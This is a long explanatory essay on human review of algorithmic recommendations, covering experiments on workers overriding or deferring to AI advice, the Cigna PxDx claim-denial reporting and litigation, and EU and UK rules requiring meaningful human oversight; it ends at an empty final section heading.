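In Weitzner's theory, someone who fully understands a model can still gain by overriding it. A worker has to forecast which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, for example whether the market will favour an investment. Half the workers are skilled and half are unskilled. Each worker knows which they are, but the employer does not.

The worker forms a private view, sees the model's forecast and then reports their own forecast. The employer also sees the model's forecast and, once the outcome is known, revises its estimate of how likely the worker is to be skilled. The worker tries to maximise that estimate because their future pay depends on it. Suppose that unskilled workers are right 60% of the time, the model 75% and skilled workers 90%, and that their errors are independent.

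The employer would like unskilled workers to report the model's forecast and skilled workers to report their own. Average accuracy would then be (0.75 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.825. But if only skilled workers ever overrode the model, overriding it would mark a worker as skilled even when the worker's own forecast was wrong, so unskilled workers would start overriding it too.

If unskilled workers always reported their own view, average accuracy would fall to (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75, no better than the model alone. Unskilled workers would not keep doing this either. An override would no longer be a sign of skill, so the employer would judge workers only on whether they were right. When an unskilled worker disagrees with the model, the model is right two times out of three, so the worker would do better to follow it.

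Behaviour settles between these extremes. With these accuracies, Weitzner's equations imply that unskilled workers follow the model in about 34% of disagreements. Average accuracy is then about 0.775, so the company gets only a third of the improvement the model could bring. The table shows the employer's estimate of the chance that a worker is skilled.

| What happens | Only skilled workers override | Unskilled workers always report their own view | Where behaviour settles |
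|---|---|---|---|
| Worker differs from the model and is right | 100% | 60% | 69% |
| Worker differs from the model and is wrong | 100% | 20% | 27% |
| Worker matches the model and is right | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Worker matches the model and is wrong | 9% | 20% | 14% |
| Average for an unskilled worker who disagrees and overrides | 100% | 33% | 41% |
| Average for an unskilled worker who disagrees and follows | 35% | 47% | 41% |

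In the last column, an unskilled worker who disagrees with the model can expect the same reputation whether they override or follow it, so they have no reason to change.

A less accurate model makes the problem worse because skilled workers disagree with it more often, so overriding it looks more like a sign of skill. In Weitzner's example, unskilled workers are right 55% of the time, the model 60% and skilled workers 62%. Unskilled workers follow the model in only 1.5% of disagreements, and the workers' average accuracy is 58.5%, below the model's 60%. Weitzner suggests that the poor record of bail judges' overrides may partly reflect the same motive.

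The unskilled worker in this theory is self-interested and understands the model correctly. An employer could remove the motive for rejecting the model's advice by agreeing not to look at its forecasts, but the data scientists who maintain the model need to see them, and the employer would lose a way to find out who is skilled. A guaranteed wage would also work, though Weitzner expects it might attract mainly unskilled workers. The problem should be small where people make many similar decisions, because the employer soon learns from their results how good they are. The theory therefore suits a treasurer's cash forecasts better than the hundreds of prices a Zara manager sets each week.

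One line of the table seems unlikely to hold in real workplaces. A worker who overrides the model and is wrong keeps a better reputation (27%) than one who agrees with it and is wrong (14%). In practice, employers may blame people more for a mistake they made against advice, and a doctor might also worry about being sued. Weitzner leaves out such blame, so where it is severe, unskilled workers should override the model less often than the theory predicts.

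### Being seen to take advice

If reputation matters, people should follow a model less when others can see them doing it. Almog (2026) tested this in *Barriers to AI Adoption* by hiring 450 freelancers on Upwork to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. After giving an answer, each worker saw the answer of an AI that was right 85% of the time and could switch to it. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers, chosen partly on a recruitment specialist's scores, would be invited back to do the same task for $20.

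For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only how many of their final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in another session with the AI.

Workers switched to the AI's answer on 30.5% of the images when their switching was private and on 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy was 79.1% in the private group and 76.4% in the visible group, a loss of about 63 correct answers for every 100 fewer switches. The visible group was no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog cancelled 14% of the private group's switches at random, that group's benefit from the AI fell to almost exactly the visible group's level.

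The workers seem to have worried about looking unsure of themselves. At the end of the job, they could choose one strength for the company to mention in public feedback. Of those who expected the feedback to show whether they had used the AI more than average, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 11.9% of those whose use of AI was private.

One of Almog's results does not fit Weitzner's theory. An employer who is already sure that a worker is good should learn little from an override, so reassuring the employer should weaken the worker's motive to override. Almog told half of the visible group that the specialist had been assured of the workers' strong record on the site. These workers avoided the AI as much as the rest of the group. Some said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they tried to meet them by using the AI less.

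Whether these workers were mistaken depends on how evaluators treat people who use AI. Almog asked 93 of the returning workers to score other workers' profiles, and paid them more if the people they scored highly went on to do well. The evaluators took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of switching and added one point for each percentage point of accuracy, so they treated three extra switches as slightly worse than one wrong answer. If other evaluators score the same way, hiding reliance on AI is a sensible way to get hired, although it reduces accuracy for the employer.

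The evaluators may have been partly right too. Of two workers with the same final score, the one who switched less probably got more answers right unaided, and might do better next time. To find out, a company could check whether heavy users of AI do worse in later sessions than other people with the same score. If they don't, the evaluators are wrong, and the company should correct them before it tries to change the workers.

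Some people avoid advice even when they have nothing to gain by avoiding it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did the same task and won a $5 bonus if their answer to one randomly chosen image was right. Everyone joined a short video call afterwards to hear whether they had won. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. The other half switched to the AI's answer on 44% of images. Those who expected the comparison switched 4.5 percentage points less often and were less accurate, at 78.2% compared with 80.9%.

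No job or money depended on the caller's opinion, so embarrassment is the most likely explanation. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people in this group said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 in the other group. Protecting their pride is understandable, but it gives an employer no reason to want the override. The effect appeared only among participants from ethnic minorities. The later and larger experiment on Upwork found no such difference, so this may have been due to chance.

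In both experiments, people dealt with strangers during one short task. Colleagues who work together for years might care more about each other's opinion, or might come to see using the model as normal. Almog mentions a study by Grimon and Mills in which child protection workers did make better decisions with a model's help. Their managers had encouraged them to consult it in team meetings and trained them in what it could and could not know, which may have reduced the stigma.

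### Overriding for somebody else's benefit

A manager may also override a model to please someone who dislikes its advice. A car-parts retailer in the United States uses a model to recommend which of nearly half a million parts each shop should stock. An average shop has room for about 25,000. The company owns some of the shops, and independent owners run the others. Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole studied the managers who can override these recommendations, and describe their results in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*.

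Managers overrode the model about as often for independent shops as for the company's own, but they were more likely to override it downward for independent shops, meaning that they declined to stock a part the model had recommended. Downward overrides made up 37% of overrides for independent shops and 7% for company shops. Managers told the researchers that independent owners were more careful with cash and suspected the model was a ploy to sell them more stock. Many of the parts that managers left out would probably have sold.

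The owners' caution could be reasonable. A part that will probably sell still ties up money until it does, and an owner who is short of cash may need that money for wages. The researchers judged overrides by whether they correctly anticipated a change in a part's chance of selling, which leaves out this cost. But the manager works for the retailer, which loses a sale whenever a shop lacks the part a customer wants, so from the retailer's point of view, a manager who acts on this caution is serving the owners' aim.

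Managers may have a personal reason to reject better advice. *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, a conference summary of the research, reports that analysts held accountable for specific outcomes tended to go along with their evaluators' views, at the expense of good judgement. Holding managers to account can therefore make their overrides worse if the people they answer to have different goals from the company's.

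Contact with shop owners can give managers useful information as well as put pressure on them. AICPA & CIMA, the accountancy body that commissioned the research, reports in *AI or human decisions* (2024) that analysts who dealt more with independent owners were better at overriding the model, because they learned things about local demand that the data did not show. Sales managers and other generalists regularly made better overrides than specialists whose main job was planning stock, while seniority and length of service made no difference.

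The retailer could separate these explanations by supplying some parts on consignment, so that the owner pays for a part only once it sells. FM magazine mentions this as a way to align the owners' interests with the company's. If owners object to the model's advice mainly because of cash, managers should override it downward far less often for those parts. If owners object because they know that local customers don't want a part, managers will have nearly as much reason as before to leave it out.

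Performance reviews create a similar conflict, because the manager has to keep working with the employee. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys. In it, 242 experienced managers evaluated an imaginary employee. A model rated how well the employee dealt with customers, and managers could use that rating or rely on their own judgement. About 60% used the model when it recommended a high rating, but only 42% did when it recommended a low one. Reluctance to use the low rating was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not with a considered view that the model was flawed.

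Letting managers change how much weight the model gave to different parts of the customer feedback raised the share who used a low rating to 63%, but letting them adjust the final score did not make them more willing to use one. The researchers explain the increase by saying that managers who had worked with the calculation felt they understood it. Managers offered a high rating accepted it just as readily without control over the weights, so they seem to have wanted an explanation only when they disliked the rating. A company that copies the idea should check how the ratings change, because managers could also use the weights to raise a low rating.

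A manager who avoids giving a low rating to escape an awkward conversation is acting out of self-interest. Colleagues may lose a bonus to someone who did worse, and the employee may miss out on help. But a manager who avoids a low rating because it would drive away someone the company needs shares the company's aim. Employees who are about to move to another team could help distinguish these motives, because their manager no longer has a relationship to protect but the company could still lose a good employee. If managers accept low ratings for these employees but not for those who are staying, they were probably protecting themselves.

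### Old habits at Zara

Zara's country managers are the best example of people who were simply mistaken. Their pay rose with revenue, and they had no employee or shop owner to protect. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that they were still following their old rule of thumb for clearing stock. Managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the model for each extra week that a price category's stock would take to run out. The model's median recommended price cut in a week was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

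Managers also liked to merge price categories. Under Zara's rules, if tops that used to cost €19.95 and €14.95 fall to the same price, they must share a price for the rest of the sale, which leaves the manager with one fewer price to set each week. When managers overrode the model, they typically left one fewer category than it had recommended. Zara's pilot had shown that merging categories too quickly loses revenue.

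Saving time can be a sensible aim for a manager with hundreds of prices to set, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because confirming the model's price would have been even quicker. Managers must also have trusted their old method more, or paid more attention to the figures it used. UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* points out that Zara had designed the new screen to resemble the old weekly reports, so the screen still emphasised stock levels and how soon stock would run out.

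This would explain why it helped to show managers their revenue figure beside the previous year's. The change was largest among the franchise managers who had followed the model least. Relative to managers of Zara's own shops, the rate of following it rose by about 15 percentage points in the lowest quarter and fell by about 5 in the highest. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because people with an unusually high or low figure one year tend to be closer to average the next. But that cannot explain the 9.5-point rise among franchise managers as a whole.

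IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) adds that managers who overrode the model more often brought in less revenue. This is weaker evidence that the overrides reduced revenue. Poor demand in a country leaves more unsold stock, which prompts managers to cut prices, and revenue there is also likely to be low whatever they do.

The effect of the new screen is more persuasive, because the screen did not change managers' pay or the cost of unsold clothes. A manager with a good reason to clear stock would still have had it afterwards. But seeing last year's figure may have reminded managers what headquarters would judge them on, and some may have followed the model to make a good impression. Zara could have tested this by giving the new screen to randomly chosen managers and telling half of them that only they would see the comparison. If that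 half had followed the model as often as those who thought headquarters was watching, the old screen would have been the problem.

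## Why people approve advice they have not checked

Managers also accept bad advice they could have caught. A claims reviewer who gets 200 recommendations a day can approve each one with a click, but she has to open and read the file to check one. If her pay is the same either way and she rarely hears about her mistakes, she has little reason to check.

### The cost of checking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. A reviewer sees advice that is right with probability pAI. She can accept it, or work out the answer herself and be right with probability pH. She gets a reward for a right decision and a penalty for a wrong one. Let V be the reward plus the penalty, which is what she gains by being right instead of wrong, and let c be the cost to her of working out the answer. She does best to accept the advice whenever

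pAI ≥ pH − c/V.

Suppose she is right 85% of the time, V is 20 and c is 2. Since c/V is 0.1, she accepts any advice that is right at least 75% of the time. Now suppose the advice is right 76% of the time, and V consists of a reward of 12 for being right and a penalty of 8 for being wrong. Accepting the advice gives her 0.76 × 12 − 0.24 × 8 = 7.2 on average, while working out the answer herself gives her 0.85 × 12 − 0.15 × 8 − 2 = 7.0. She therefore accepts the advice, even though she knows exactly how accurate it is and her own judgement is nine percentage points better.

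Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, but her employer may not mind. It pays for her time, so if a mistake harms the company no more than it harms her, it should prefer that she move on to the next case. A conflict arises when mistakes do much more harm to the company, or to the people affected, than to the reviewer. If V is 200 for the company, it wants her to check any advice that is right less than 84% of the time, but she will still approve advice without checking if it is right at least 75% of the time.

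A heavier workload raises c, because spending time on one case leaves less for the others. Poor feedback lowers V, because a reviewer who never learns of a mistake seldom faces consequences for it. The rule leaves out a quicker option, which is to glance at the advice for obvious errors without working out the whole answer.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues suggest a bonus for reviewers who work out an answer themselves and get it right. A bonus of c/pH, which is 2/0.85 or about 2.35 in the example, exactly makes up for the effort.

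One experiment tested bonuses on 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence, then chose to accept the suggestion or answer for themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to answer for themselves. A third earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 6p if they had chosen to answer for themselves when the AI had low confidence.

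| Payment | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Chose to answer, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's suggestion. But when there was a bonus on every image, people often chose to answer for themselves and then entered what the AI had suggested. Some of them no doubt agreed with it, but others told the researchers they did this to collect the bonus.

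The targeted bonus looks better, though the evidence for it is weak. It raised accuracy by one percentage point, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The paper reports this as statistically significant, but an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people could not distinguish a difference this small from chance. On images that people usually identify better than the AI, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, which is more encouraging but still uncertain with groups this small.

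People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying the averages in the table gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for people without a bonus. A company with a queue of cases might therefore be worse off paying for more careful review, unless mistakes are expensive.

### Does better AI make people careless?

Athey and colleagues' theory predicts that people will put in less effort as the AI improves. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper by Dell'Acqua from about 2022, tested a similar prediction on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the résumés from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew who was good at maths. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and up to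 $20 more for accuracy.

Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was correct about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate theirs was. They practised on the first 12 résumés, with feedback on each decision. The table shows estimates for the remaining 32 résumés and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters agreed with it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
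|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each résumé than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. This suggests that the weaker AI made recruiters work harder, not that the better AI made them lazier. Recruiters with the weaker AI did not open significantly more sections of each résumé, however, so they may have spent the extra time thinking about what they had already seen.

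Dell'Acqua concludes that a company may get better decisions from people by giving them a worse AI. Recruiters given the weaker AI were about one point more accurate than those given the stronger one, a difference that could easily be chance. They had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but this was only borderline statistically significant.

Recruiters with the 85% AI were right only 74% of the time. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have done about ten points better. Judging from these figures, the recruiters rejected roughly 18 correct recommendations and accepted 7 incorrect ones in every 100 résumés. Most of their mistakes came from overriding the AI, so a company with this AI would have done better to follow it than to replace it with a worse one. More effort would have helped only if it had made recruiters better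 at telling which recommendations were wrong.

Neither experiment used a language model. The closest evidence is still the 2025 survey in which knowledge workers described their own critical thinking. Language models could raise or lower c. A ten-page draft takes longer to check than a yes-or-no recommendation, but a model can also cite the contract paragraph its advice depends on, and a reviewer can then check in a minute whether that paragraph supports the advice.

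### Blame for disagreeing

A reviewer who has checked a case and thinks the model is wrong may still approve its advice, because she expects more blame for a mistake made by overriding the advice than for one made by following it. The wish to look skilled can have the opposite effect, leading people to override good advice.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment published in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share was half when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the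 radiologist had disagreed.

Jurors may have been right to expect more of a radiologist who had received a warning. But how careless it was to dismiss the warning depends on how often the AI gives false alarms. If 95 of every 100 alarms are false, a careful radiologist will dismiss most of them, but a jury will hear only about a dismissed alarm that was real.

In the version where the AI also missed the bleeding, some jurors learned its false omission rate. This is the share of scans the AI calls normal that actually show a problem. With this information, the proportion siding with the patient fell from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right until they are told otherwise.

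Radiologists face much less legal risk from accepting a false alarm than from dismissing a real one. The patient has some anxious days and another scan, which somebody pays for, but is unlikely to sue. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that a radiologist who disagrees with AI and is wrong can expect that "this will be used against you". Fear of a lawsuit does not always lead to a bad decision. Suppose a radiologist would correctly dismiss 98 of 100 alarms but miss two real bleeds. Finding those two may well be worth scanning all 100 patients again. For a finding that is rarely dangerous, the same caution would mostly produce needless tests.

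A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, shows that a radiologist's workflow affects how people assign blame. In both versions of the story, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly found no bleeding. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the study's preprint, reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist read it twice.

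The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so a first reading may remove most of the extra blame. Since the radiologist was just as wrong the second time, jurors seem to have given credit for signs of independent judgement, although they might just have been impressed by the extra work. Bernstein acknowledges in an interview with AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer. A hospital that wants its radiologists to feel free to disagree with AI would have to pay for that time.

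The pattern extends beyond scans and American juries. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

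When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German doctors rated them 6.03 and 5.31. A doctor who rejected the standard dose also departed from normal practice, so the lower rating is not purely a penalty for disagreeing with AI. The results for the unusual dose are more revealing, because rejecting the AI's advice then meant giving the normal treatment. Even so, no group rated doctors who rejected it clearly higher than doctors who accepted it. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario.

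All these participants judged a short written story, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims also settle before they reach a jury. The experiments show that doctors have a motive to accept an AI's advice, but they did not test whether doctors who know about this blame become more likely to accept it.

### When the organisation gains from speed

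An employer can make careless approval more likely by rewarding speed, and it may have little reason to stop if the mistakes save it money. The best-documented case is the American health insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

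PxDx, a simple model by today's standards, compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for it and flags any mismatch. A company doctor then signs the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, and *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* (Becker's) quotes the same doctor as saying that 50 denials took ten seconds. In many states, insurance rules require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

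One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician had ordered a vitamin D blood test because he had bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed the refusal letter denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

Cigna told ProPublica, which published the investigation with The Capitol Forum, that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. This benefits patients whose claims have those codes, but it does not explain why a doctor needed to sign the denials of other claims.

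The effort model assumes that the organisation wants the right answer and the reviewer would rather save time. But an insurer may not always want the right answer, because wrongly denying claims can save it money. If it wrongly denies $350 claims and one patient in 20 appeals successfully, it keeps an average of $332.50 per claim, before the cost of handling appeals. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would pay such bills to avoid the trouble of appealing, according to a summary by Consumer Action (2023). Bonuses for careful review will not help much when a company profits from mistakes, because it has no reason to offer them.

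Speed targets add to the pressure. Debby Day, who worked for Cigna as a medical director for nearly 15 years, reviewed requests to approve care in advance. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), she says that managers put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. Cigna tracked how many minutes its doctors spent on cases. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," Day said. This is one former employee's account, and the files she reviewed came from nurses, not from a model. But a time target discourages checking whoever prepares the recommendation, because a doctor who stops to check one case falls behind on the rest.

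If a decision later turns out to be wrong, the doctor's name is on it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a system they had little control over fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Cigna's medical directors are in a similar position, since the company chose what PxDx would flag and let them sign denials in batches. The radiologist in the mock trials is too, since jurors had to judge the radiologist's care but not the hospital that bought the AI or set the workload. But blame can also reach the company, as it did when patients sued Cigna over PxDx.

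That lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in a federal court in California in July 2023. The patients allege that Cigna used an algorithm to reject insurance claims without the individual examination that California law requires. Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the judge rejected some of the patients' legal claims but gave them time to amend their complaint.

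The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, when they asked for more time in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the proposed timetable, the patients would have until 29 October 2026 to file their argument for suing on behalf of everyone affected, and the last reply on that question would follow in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. In late 2026, therefore, the courts still had to decide whether reviews like these were lawful.

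### Telling rubber-stamping from justified deference

People can have good reason to approve a recommendation quickly. If a bank has tested a model on thousands of recent small loans and found that it outperforms the loan officers, an officer is justified in accepting its recommendation on a similar loan without working through the accounts. Doing that work herself would take time and probably make the decision worse.

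The officer can still check the application. The test covered small loans to existing customers, so she should notice if the applicant is new or if the form says 5,000 where the applicant asked for 50,000. These checks take seconds and can lead her to reject the recommendation, so an officer who makes them is not rubber-stamping. Day did not need to repeat anyone's medical reasoning to catch a similar mistake in a request to evaluate a newborn for epilepsy, where a nurse had listed the mother as the patient.

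By this standard, Cigna's doctors were rubber-stamping if they signed batches of denials without opening the files, whether or not PxDx was accurate. In that case, the signatures gave patients the false impression that a doctor had considered their claims. Patients lost little else if PxDx was accurate, but if it was often wrong, they also lost money they were owed. Cigna could show how accurate it was by having independent doctors read a random sample of the denied claims.

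An auditor can tell very little from the approval rate alone about whether a reviewer checks recommendations. Suppose that 10 of a model's 1,000 recommendations are bad. A careful reviewer who catches eight of them and wrongly overrides none approves 99.2%, while a reviewer who approves everything without checking approves 100%. If the auditor re-examines 200 randomly chosen approvals from each, they can expect to find about two errors by the reviewer who didn't check and fewer than one by the careful reviewer. That difference is too small to judge anyone on. The auditor would learn more from cases where a check should have raised doubts, such as those with missing data or low model confidence.

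Records of what reviewers opened, and for how long, are useful mainly for proving that a file was not read, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A file that stays open for five minutes may also have gone unread, because the reviewer may have left the desk. And people who know that their employer counts minutes will learn to leave files open, just as participants in the bonus experiment learned to enter the AI's answer as their own.

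A judgement that the reviewer records before seeing the model's advice is harder to fake. Over a few hundred cases, these records show how often she first disagrees with the model, how often she then changes her answer to match it, and whether she was right to. If she usually changes her answer when the model is right and keeps her own when it is wrong, she is reviewing the advice. If she changes it every time, the organisation needs the model's error rate for each type of case to tell whether her deference is justified. Counting successful appeals would underestimate that rate, because many people who wrongly receive a $350 bill will pay it without appealing.

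## Making human review change decisions

A European lender that copied Cigna's batch signatures would risk breaking the law, because European and British rules call for a person to play a real part in many important decisions. Lawmakers have mostly left organisations to work out what that part should be.

### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives online credit applications and recruitment as examples. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask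 for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

An organisation could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a reviewer who does almost nothing. European data protection authorities rule this out in their guidance and say the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance sets no minimum time per case and no rate at which reviewers should disagree with the model.

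In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The test is how far the score determines the result, regardless of who makes the final decision. But the court did not specify how often a bank must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it. The score's accuracy isn't part of the test either, so the ruling could cover a loan officer who follows a well-tested score for good reasons as well as one who never opens the file.

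The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states' first draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their position in October 2026, with negotiations between the EU institutions still to come. The existing article therefore still applies.

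The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Under the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must also be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains in *Interactive workshop* (2025) that organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

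These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that buys a hiring model in 2026 could therefore use it for years without these duties applying.

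The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. According to the copy of the law published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing and border control. For other systems, the word "effectively" is hard to apply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with it. It is easier for an inspector to check that a stop button works than that a tired reviewer will press it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act concentrates on suppliers and does too little about design and context as causes of over-reliance. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying these duties, which may settle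 some of these problems.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about what counts. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. British organisations have more freedom than European ones to automate important decisions, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. British organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

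In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) list practical questions that anyone designing a review has to answer: which options the reviewer has, what data she sees, how much time she gets and what she is liable for. The laws leave most of these choices to the organisation, which may prefer the cheapest answer to each.

### Can reviewers do what the rules ask?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some stress that officials are free to override the model, and some require the official's input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them give people a job they cannot do, because people are poor at recognising when a model is wrong, and that putting a person in charge of a flawed model therefore does not fix it.

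Green thinks human oversight policies also do harm. An agency can introduce a flawed model, reassure the public that an official checks every decision, and blame the official when something goes wrong. As Chiodo and colleagues summarise the argument, human oversight gives the algorithm legitimacy and protects the agency and its supplier from accountability. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

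The bail study supports Green on accuracy, since most judges did worse than the model when they overrode it. But a few did better, and Peru's managers assigned difficult cases better than a program did, so Green's "cannot" is too strong. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have abandoned if they couldn't have promised human review.

AlgoSoc describes a role-play that suggests how such a promise could mislead the people who make it. Participants played developers, reviewers or people affected by a health or welfare system. Every group received the same information, but each tended to assume that the others knew more and had more control. If real developers expect reviewers to catch unfair decisions, and reviewers expect developers to have prevented them, nobody may be looking for them.

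Catching errors is only one reason to have a reviewer, however. AlgoSoc lists eight roles for reviewers that Crootof, Kaminski and Price identified in 2023. A reviewer may also give reasons for a decision, treat the person affected with dignity, take responsibility, slow a system down or limit the damage when it fails. Another role is to signal that some kind of regulatory work has taken place, which is close to Green's complaint.

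Appeals are the best reply to Green. An applicant who contests a refusal can tell the reviewer that a debt on her file belongs to somebody with the same name. The model did not have that fact, so the reviewer has a specific reason to override it. The reviewer also handles a few hundred contested cases instead of thousands of routine ones. Review is less useful for explaining decisions. A reviewer who approved a model's refusal may not know what led to it, and may give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

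Responsibility depends on what the reviewer can do. Chiodo and colleagues describe a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and its human operator was allegedly watching a phone. The system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. Criminal liability fell on the operator, not Uber. The operator may have deserved some of the blame, but no one could have prevented the crash in the time the warning allowed.

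These purposes justify having a reviewer whom people can reach and who has the time and power to change the result. They are a poor argument for having someone sign every decision, and they do little to answer Green's point about accuracy.

### When people and models do better together

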